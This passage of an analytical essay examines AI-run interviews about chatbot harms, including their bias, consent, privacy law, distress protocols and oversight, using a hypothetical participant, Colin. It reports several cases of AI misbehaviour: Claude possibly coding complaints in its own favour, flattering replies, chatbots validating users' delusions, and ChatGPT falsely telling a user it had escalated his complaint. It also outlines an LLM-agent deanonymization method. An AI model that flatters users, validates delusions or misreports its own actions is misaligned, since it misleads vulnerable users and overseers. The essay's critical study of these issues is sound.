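However, the interviewer hadn't asked directly about many of the things in that analysis, and Claude inferred people's occupations and career stages from passing remarks. If teachers talked less about their own jobs than programmers did, they would look less worried. Anthropic says the results should be confirmed with structured surveys.

Claude may also be biased in its own favour. It wrote the follow-up questions, coded the answers and proposed the quotes, so this bias could enter at each stage. An overall agreement rate can't detect it, because a coder that is right about 95% of complaints about rival products and 80% of complaints about Claude could still look accurate on average. Researchers could test for the bias by swapping the product names in complaints and checking whether Claude codes them differently. They could also have another company's model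 and a few human coders repeat the work. Outsiders could start with the released transcripts of the 1,250 professionals, which they can analyse without Anthropic's help.

### What people say and what they did

A company that runs both the interview and the product can, in principle, compare users' accounts with their behaviour. Anthropic tried a rough version of this with the professionals. In their interviews, 65% described AI's main role in their work as *augmentation* (working on tasks with them) and 35% as *automation* (doing tasks for them). In Anthropic's separate data on how people use Claude, 47% of tasks were augmentation and 49% were automation.

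Anthropic lists several possible explanations, including that people overstate how much they contribute. The crowdworkers were also different people from the Claude users in the comparison, for example, and they may have used other chatbots for some tasks or reworked Claude's output after the chat ended.

One figure is also a share of people, while the other is a share of tasks. If 65 of 100 people always work together with the AI and give it 10 tasks a week each, and the other 35 always delegate and give it 20 each, then 650 of the 1,350 tasks, or 48%, are augmentation. This nearly reproduces the gap even if everyone describes their work accurately. People who delegate could easily get through more tasks, so the comparison isn't good evidence that self-reports are wrong.

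The wellbeing study improved on this by linking each participant's survey, interview and account data. It found almost no relationship between how much people used Claude and how they felt. The account data also let researchers examine what Claude did. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* reports that, in the spring, 8% of women's conversations contained flattering replies from Claude, compared with 2.6% of men's. By September the figures were 1% and 0.5%. Participants could hardly have supplied those numbers, since someone who gets a flattering reply may just think it's correct.

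The same problem appears in an analysis of about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, the month of the large interview study. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that Anthropic's researchers looked for exchanges that could distort a user's view of reality, such as Claude confirming that a partner was manipulative without asking any questions. They found severe potential for this in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. The affected users initially rated these conversations positively, so an AI interviewer that asked about their experience that week might have recorded only satisfaction.

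It's hard to turn such a rate into a number of people. If every user has 100 conversations a year and the conversations counted in the rate are spread at random, about 7% of users will have at least one. If they all come from a few people whose every conversation is counted, the figure is less than 0.1%. The rate also measures potential harm, so some of these users presumably asked a friend for a second opinion and came to no harm, but someone would have to ask them to find out.

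Outside researchers have had limited opportunities to make such checks. In a pilot that Anthropic described in 2026, three outside groups, including the AI evaluation organisation METR, designed their own studies of Claude usage. Anthropic gave them aggregated results, after a legal review and a manual check of the output, but no raw conversations. This protects users' privacy, but it prevents researchers from checking whether Claude told a particular participant what the participant says it did.

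Anthropic's terms for later interviews similarly allow it to combine people's answers with summaries of their usage. For instance, the summaries could show that people who complain of dependence chat more at night, but not whether the user or the chatbot first suggested cutting off a friend.

### Chat logs and reports from families

Researchers need a user's own chat logs to check that user's account. Moore and colleagues studied such logs from 19 volunteers. The logs show what a user had written just before the chatbot claimed to be sentient, which people would struggle to recall months later. But neither the logs from 19 volunteers nor the 80,508 interviews can show how common such claims are.

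The 185 reports are most informative about severe harm, where interviews with active users are weakest. Morrin and colleagues counted 39 people who had been admitted to hospital, 16 of them involuntarily, along with 17 who had lost their homes and 9 who had been arrested. Clinicians judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 reports, and in 50 of these the chatbot had apparently validated the beliefs. Only 7 reports involved Claude, while 126 involved ChatGPT. This doesn't show that Claude is safer, because ChatGPT has many more users, but a study of Claude users would miss most of these people however good its questions were.

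Most people who said when the harm began gave a date between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made ChatGPT excessively sycophantic, and that ChatGPT began to remember earlier chats the same month. The timing is a reason to investigate those changes, but it doesn't prove that they caused harm, because more people were also using chatbots by then and the dates come from only 86 reports. A company that interviewed a random sample of its users every month might notice such a rise sooner.

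The 21% who went to hospital are a share of people who chose to report a complaint, not of all chatbot users. One of the paper's authors is chief executive of the support group that collected the complaints. Two others receive unrelated research funding from OpenAI, which had no role in the study.

Relatives and friends, who wrote 90 of the reports, also answered different questions. Their form asked directly whether the person had isolated themselves, and 84% of their reports described isolation, compared with 31% of first-hand ones. The question may explain some of that gap. But only relatives reported divorces (11) or the loss of child custody (5). Four of their reports described a suicide, which interviews with users could not have collected.

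## What do researchers owe people who report AI harms to an AI?

At a minimum, researchers should let participants know who will read their answers, and have a person ready to step in if the interview upsets them. The law often requires less, especially of a private company in the US that interviews its own users.

Colin, the retired bus driver, came to believe that a chatbot was passing on messages from his dead sister. Suppose the chatbot was Claude, and that Colin lives in Cork, Ireland, and still has an account. One evening a pop-up invites him to talk to Anthropic Interviewer about his experiences with AI.

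### Before he agrees

Colin needs to know that an AI will ask the questions, which company made it, and who can read the transcript. He also needs to know whether the company may train models on his answers or link them to records of how he uses the product. A few lines can cover much of this. Beeple's *Privacy notice* for interviews about how people work states that the interviewer is an AI assistant from Anthropic, that Anthropic processes each turn, and that Beeple's product team can read the full raw transcript.

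Anthropic writes that it tells each participant how it plans to use their responses before they agree. Colin could find more detail in Anthropic's terms for interviews completed on or after 23 March 2026, and in Anthropic's supplemental privacy policy:

| Colin's question | Anthropic's published answer |
|---|---|
| Who can read the transcript? | Staff who need to, and the Trust and Safety team if the session is flagged. Outsiders such as researchers or journalists may also get it, depending on his choices during the session |
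| Can Anthropic publish it? | Yes, without identifying details, depending on his choices |
| Can Anthropic train models on it? | Yes |
| Will Anthropic join it to his usage data? | It may combine his answers with aggregated summaries of his usage, and with his answers in other interviews |
| What happens if he gets upset, or reports a serious harm? | No specific answer |

Anthropic makes publication and outside sharing depend on Colin's choices, but it doesn't do the same for research and improvements, which can include model training. The policy lists consent as one possible legal basis for training, but only "where requested". Colin can't tell from this whether he could take part but refuse to have his answers used for training.

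The sharing clause is also broader than it looks. Anthropic may share "Study Participation Data" with outsiders, and it defines that term to include account data. Read literally, the clause means a journalist could receive Colin's account data as well as what he typed. Anthropic may not intend this, but participants shouldn't have to work out from a definition what could be shared.

In its terms for the December 2025 interviews, Anthropic promised that staff who reviewed responses directly would see them without the user's ID, and that it would store interviews for up to five years. It doesn't repeat either promise in the newer terms, and refers participants to its main privacy policy for how long it keeps data.

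Consent would mean more if researchers asked for it both before and after the interview. When the pop-up appears, Colin doesn't know that he will end up describing his sister. After the interview, he could read the transcript, delete parts of it, and decide separately whether it can be used for training, published, or shown to outside readers. Anthropic should also tell him at the start that refusing won't affect his account.

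### Which laws protect him

Colin lives in the EU, so he has a right to know that the interviewer is an AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies that provide chatbots must make this clear from the start of the first interaction unless it is obvious, and the Commission wants that exception read narrowly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* explains that in July an amending law postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but not this disclosure rule. Systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content in machine-readable form, but they get no extra time to meet the disclosure rule.

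Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell Colin whose model is interviewing him. A university could put its own logo on an OpenAI model, write "You are talking to an AI" at the top and comply. The text in the European Commission's *Article 50* also requires that people be told about emotion recognition, so a team whose voice interviewer inferred distress from how Colin sounded would have to tell him. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, so a university's purpose-built interviewer may be exempt from these duties. An experiment that doesn't tell participants whether the interviewer is human would probably need that exemption.

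The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is stricter about health data than about most other information. If Colin mentions a diagnosis, the company needs a special justification to use it, such as his explicit consent or a law that permits the research and sets safeguards. The law firm Matheson notes that commercial research can count as a legitimate interest, but for health data that isn't enough on its own. Draft guidelines from the EDPB (2026), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, reserve the GDPR's research rules for "genuinely scientific" work and list six factors for judging this. A company that uses the same interviews for science, product improvement and model training may find it harder to show that all three uses are research.

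Researchers can avoid the problem by asking participants to leave out health details, as Anthropic's AI interviewer did with the app developer who later published the conversation. That makes sense in a study of people's hopes for AI, but it would remove much of what a researcher studying harm wants to know.

If Colin lived in Ohio, he would have less protection. The main US rule on research with people, the Common Rule, relies on *institutional review boards* (IRBs), committees that check a study's risks and consent process before it starts. But the rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or regulates (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*). It usually doesn't cover a company that pays for its own interviews, though the company can choose to hire an independent board. Health privacy law wouldn't help much either, because the US health privacy act, HIPAA,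 governs technology designed for healthcare settings but not general-purpose chatbots, as King (2025) told Congress in *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users*.

American universities also have some discretion over studies without federal money. JD Supra's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* reports that members of NACHRP, the successor to a federal advisory committee on research with people, think any such study with more than minimal risk should still go to a full institutional review board (IRB). An AI interview about delusions would surely carry that much risk. But the board would have little guidance, because IRBs have no AI-specific federal regulations to follow, according to CenterWatch's *Key Ways AI is Impacting IRB Review*.

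### If the interview upsets him

Researchers who interview survivors of violence or disasters usually write a *distress protocol* in advance, which sets out what the interviewer does if someone becomes upset. The details vary, but a typical one goes like this:

1. Before the interview, the researcher asks how the participant is doing, where they are and whom to call in an emergency. They agree on how to pause or stop.
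2. If the participant cries, goes silent or seems agitated, the interviewer stops asking questions and offers a break, a different topic or an end to the interview.
3. If the distress continues, or the participant mentions suicide, the interviewer asks directly whether they are safe and brings in a clinician who is on call.
4. Somebody contacts the participant within a day or two, and the researcher reports any serious distress to the ethics board.

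An AI interviewer can manage the second step, but a person has to do the third. A person should take over if Colin mentions wanting to die or to hurt somebody, if he still seems to believe that his sister is writing to him, or if he asks for a human. Someone should also check on him if he leaves halfway through a painful answer. The software records only a closed window, so this is easy to miss. To reach him, the researcher needs his phone number and his permission to use it.

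People don't always say that they are upset, so a report button like the one Ivey and colleagues used would help. Their button sent the research team a record to review, which works for reporting an offensive question. If someone is in danger, a review the next morning is too late, so the alert has to reach a person on duty.

Keeping people on duty is the expensive part. Anthropic invited users for one week in December 2025 and got about 80,500 interviews. If one participant in a thousand had needed to talk to a person, staff would have had to take about 80 calls, or 11 or 12 a day, at all hours and in dozens of languages. A company studying harm could instead send invitations in small batches, in the languages and hours that its clinicians can cover, though the study would take longer.

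Anthropic's published terms contain no protocol for responding to participants in distress. Its Trust and Safety team may review sessions flagged under the Usage Policy, but checking whether a conversation breaks the rules is different from looking after the participant. Anthropic may well have unpublished procedures for this, and if so, participants should know about them before they start.

### Talking to a chatbot again

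The usual protocols don't account for the interviewer being the same sort of thing that harmed Colin. If he has been avoiding chatbots, taking part would mean spending fifteen minutes with one. For someone who was dependent on them, that could make it harder to stay away.

For someone who was deluded, the AI interviewer could become part of the delusion. Under the December 2025 terms, Claude could draw on a participant's earlier chats when interviewing them, if they had switched on its Memory feature. Suppose Colin's old chats contain his sister's nickname for him, and the interviewer uses it. Colin might take this ordinary personalisation as proof that she is still there. Anthropic's newer terms don't mention Memory, so he can't tell from them whether this could happen today.

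Nobody seems to have measured how often an AI interview leads people to relapse. A cautious researcher would start by interviewing people who recovered long ago, then ask about their chatbot use a day and a week later. Even if none of the 100 people in a pilot relapsed, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

A reason to still use an AI to interview people like Colin is that some of them won't talk to anybody else. Tirumala and colleagues suggest AI voice interviewers for sensitive topics where people may want to look good in front of a human, and for hours when no human is available. Colin might be awake at three in the morning and ready to talk for the first time about what happened. If the study offers only a person during office hours, the researcher may never hear from him or record what the chatbot did to him.

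Human interviewers can hurt people too. One might smile at the wrong moment, argue with Colin about the afterlife or turn out to know his cousin. Interviewers can also suffer from hearing stories of harm week after week.

But Tirumala and colleagues also say that AI interviewers are most useful when follow-up questions aren't pivotal and emotion isn't central. An interview about a sister's death meets neither condition. A reasonable compromise is to offer a human interviewer, a written form or an AI, and to steer people who were dependent or deluded towards the first two unless they ask for the AI. This makes the responses somewhat harder to compare, since people who choose an AI probably differ from those who don't. Researchers need much less caution with someone whom hiring software rejected unfairly.

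### What 17 interviewers worried about

*Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing*, which its authors presented in June 2026, approaches these questions from the interviewer's side. Each of 17 interviewers questioned a researcher who was playing an interviewee, while a second researcher put in follow-up questions written by GPT-4o. The interviewers judged those questions twice, before and after they learned where the questions came from. They raised five concerns:

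1. An AI might say something offensive or bizarre. One interviewer imagined it insulting an immigrant's accent, and had no idea how they would smooth things over.
2. Interviewees might feel disrespected, because an AI can't read a face and because a human who is watching its suggestions looks distracted. Interviewers worried about this more with vulnerable people.
3. People who aren't used to such systems might get a worse interview. One compared it to automated customer service that works only for callers who know the right keywords.
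4. It may be unclear who is responsible when the AI gets something wrong.
5. An AI that listens or transcribes may capture things it shouldn't, and uploading interviews to an outside company may break an institution's rules. Interviewers thought they had to disclose the AI, but feared that doing so would cost them trust.

Ten of the 17 interviewers were novices, and only two had published more than three papers using such methods. There was no real interviewee, and a human chose which questions to voice. The study therefore provides a good list of things to check for, but it can't show how often any of them happens. Two interviewers partly disagreed with the rest. They thought an AI following established language guidelines often asks appropriate questions and can make fewer mistakes than people do, especially if a human can intervene.

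One interviewer would accept blame for a model they had built for interviewing, but considered mistakes normal in a general-purpose one. This seems backwards for interviews about harm, because anyone who uses a general-purpose model to interview Colin has chosen it knowing that it makes mistakes.

The third concern has some support from research on hiring, in which neurodivergent applicants told Sakib and colleagues that AI interviews excluded them. In research on AI harm, heavy chatbot users would find the format easy, while someone who has never used a chatbot but whose benefit claim was rejected by an algorithm might struggle with it.

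The paper's main remedy is for a human to approve every AI-written question before the interviewee sees it. That would catch a lot of problems, but it requires a person in every interview, which removes most of the reason for using an AI. Running the model on the university's own machines, as Guven's team did, addresses the worry about outside companies without requiring a person in every interview.

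### Withdrawing and staying anonymous

Suppose Colin finishes the interview and regrets it a week later. Anthropic lets participants exercise their data rights by email. If the company relied on his consent, the GDPR allows him to withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing has to be as easy as agreeing was. Writing an email is arguably harder than clicking on a pop-up. If the company relied on a legitimate interest instead, he can object, but the company can sometimes refuse.

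Even a company that agrees to delete an interview can't recall a transcript that strangers have downloaded, and it is very hard to remove one interview from a model already trained on it. Researchers could wait 30 days before they publish anything or train on the interviews, and tell participants when that period ends. Until then, they have to keep some link between each person and their transcript so they can find the right one to delete.

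Removing names from a detailed story doesn't make it anonymous. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify scientists from the transcripts that Anthropic published after its first study of professionals. A language model found that 24 of the 125 scientists had mentioned published work. A second model with web search then looked for the publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Li checked the seven most confident results by hand and accepted six. Some were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee.

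In several cases, people had revealed the details that identified the project when answering the AI interviewer's follow-up questions. Questions that make an account more specific, and so more useful, also make it easier to trace.

Li doesn't report confirming the matches with the scientists. Scientists are also unusually easy to find because they publish descriptions of their work, and most people harmed by a chatbot haven't published anything. But a few ordinary details can quickly narrow down who someone is. If one in 1,000 people in a city of 200,000 is a retired bus driver, and one in 50 of those has recently lost a sister, only four people fit, and Colin's neighbours could recognise him without searching online.

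Anthropic replied to Li that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the AI interviewer had told people in the general workforce sample that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, which many would take as a promise of anonymity. Li asked Anthropic to take the data down, at least temporarily, and to ask participants for consent again. By 8 January 2026, Anthropic had only clarified the dataset's description.

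US research rules fit this problem poorly. Under the Common Rule, information is identifiable if the researcher can "readily" ascertain whose it is, and research on non-identifiable information falls outside the rule (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A university that received Colin's interview without his name might therefore not need its board's approval to study it. CenterWatch quotes a federal advisory committee's view that research with AI and big data exposes "the limits of the traditional concept of identifiability".

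Ivey and colleagues avoided the risk by not publishing any transcripts, but that makes their work harder to check. A researcher could instead publish summaries and short quotations, and let other researchers read the full transcripts under a contract that forbids them to identify anyone.

### Lawsuits and duties to act

An interview could also end up in court. DLA Piper's *AI Companion Tech Governance* (2026) counts more than 25 private US cases over chatbots and mental health, alongside investigations and lawsuits by state attorneys general. If Colin sued Anthropic, the company would already have his interview, and its policy allows it to use responses to investigate and resolve disputes. Its lawyers might quote a polite remark such as "it was a comfort at first". They might also point to a detail he later told differently, even if the AI interviewer's question had suggested it. The transcript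 could also help him, because it records what he said before he had a lawyer.

University researchers can't promise complete secrecy either. In the 2010s, US courts ordered Boston College to hand over confidential interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland. For some health-related studies, American researchers can get a *certificate of confidentiality*, which bars them from disclosing identifiable information in most legal proceedings. Every researcher can at least tell participants who are suing or might sue to talk to their lawyer before the interview.

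It's less clear whether a company has to act on what it hears. Suppose Colin reports that Claude told him to stop taking his heart tablets. US law doesn't generally oblige anyone to rescue a stranger, but a company that knew of a danger in its product and did nothing would be in a weaker legal position if somebody else got hurt. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including serious harm to a person's health, but one unverified account may not count. Anthropic's policy permits it to use interview data to protect someone's safety, but doesn't commit it to act.

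In the EU, if a patient mentions a suspected side effect in a drug company's market research, the company has to handle it as a possible safety report. AI companies could treat harms reported in interviews the same way. A staff member would read each serious report, check the chat log with the participant's permission, and tell the participant what they found.

A company that earns billions of dollars could probably afford to have someone read every flagged interview. In the earlier example, the coder looking for delusions flagged 3,016 of 80,000 interviews. At ten minutes each, reading them would take one person about 500 hours, or roughly three months. The company would still miss the cases that the coder didn't flag.

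The AI interviewer also shouldn't promise more than will happen. ChatGPT told Brooks that it had escalated his complaint when it couldn't, and a second false promise would be worse than saying nothing. If a person reads the account, it's worth telling the participant. The job applicants in the study by Sakib and colleagues felt devalued partly because nobody acknowledged them.

### Who checks the company?

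Anthropic sells the product that Colin is complaining about. It also decides what to ask him, analyses his answers and chooses what to publish. Its findings may be sound, but outsiders can't see what it left out. Other researchers have interests too. A frightening result gets a university more attention, and a group that helps people sue may prefer harsher accounts.

One remedy is to have an outside organisation do the interviews, but the company may still see the answers. Listen Labs, which runs AI interviews, tells participants in its *Study Privacy Policy* that it shares their responses with any organisation that sponsors the study. The contract could require the outside organisation to keep the raw transcripts to itself, but the company would then find it harder to check Colin's chat log or fix the fault he reported, unless he agreed to be identified.

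*Preregistration*, publishing the questions and analysis plan before collecting any data, makes it harder to quietly drop an embarrassing result. It takes little work, but it suits interviews less well than experiments, because the most important finding may be one nobody planned to look for. Researchers can still report such findings if they label them as unplanned. A company could still register questions that are unlikely to uncover harm, or register a study and never publish it, so it should also commit to a publication date.

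Independent access to the transcripts would help the most, but it is the hardest to arrange. Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers shows some of the difficulties, although it used ordinary conversations rather than interviews. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, three groups each had about 250,000 conversations to study, but Anthropic paid for the analyses and checked every output for quality, privacy and safety before passing it on. Those are good reasons for a review, but a company that reviews outputs could also hold back something embarrassing. An independent referee could examine whatever the company withholds.

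Outside researchers would need full interview transcripts, because a summary doesn't show whether the AI interviewer steered the participant's answers. They could read the transcripts on a secure system without taking copies, but this is slow and requires staff to run the system. Participants also lose some privacy, because another stranger reads their story. Colin might be happy for a university psychiatrist to read about his sister but not for Anthropic's engineers to, or the other way round, so the consent form should ask about each separately.
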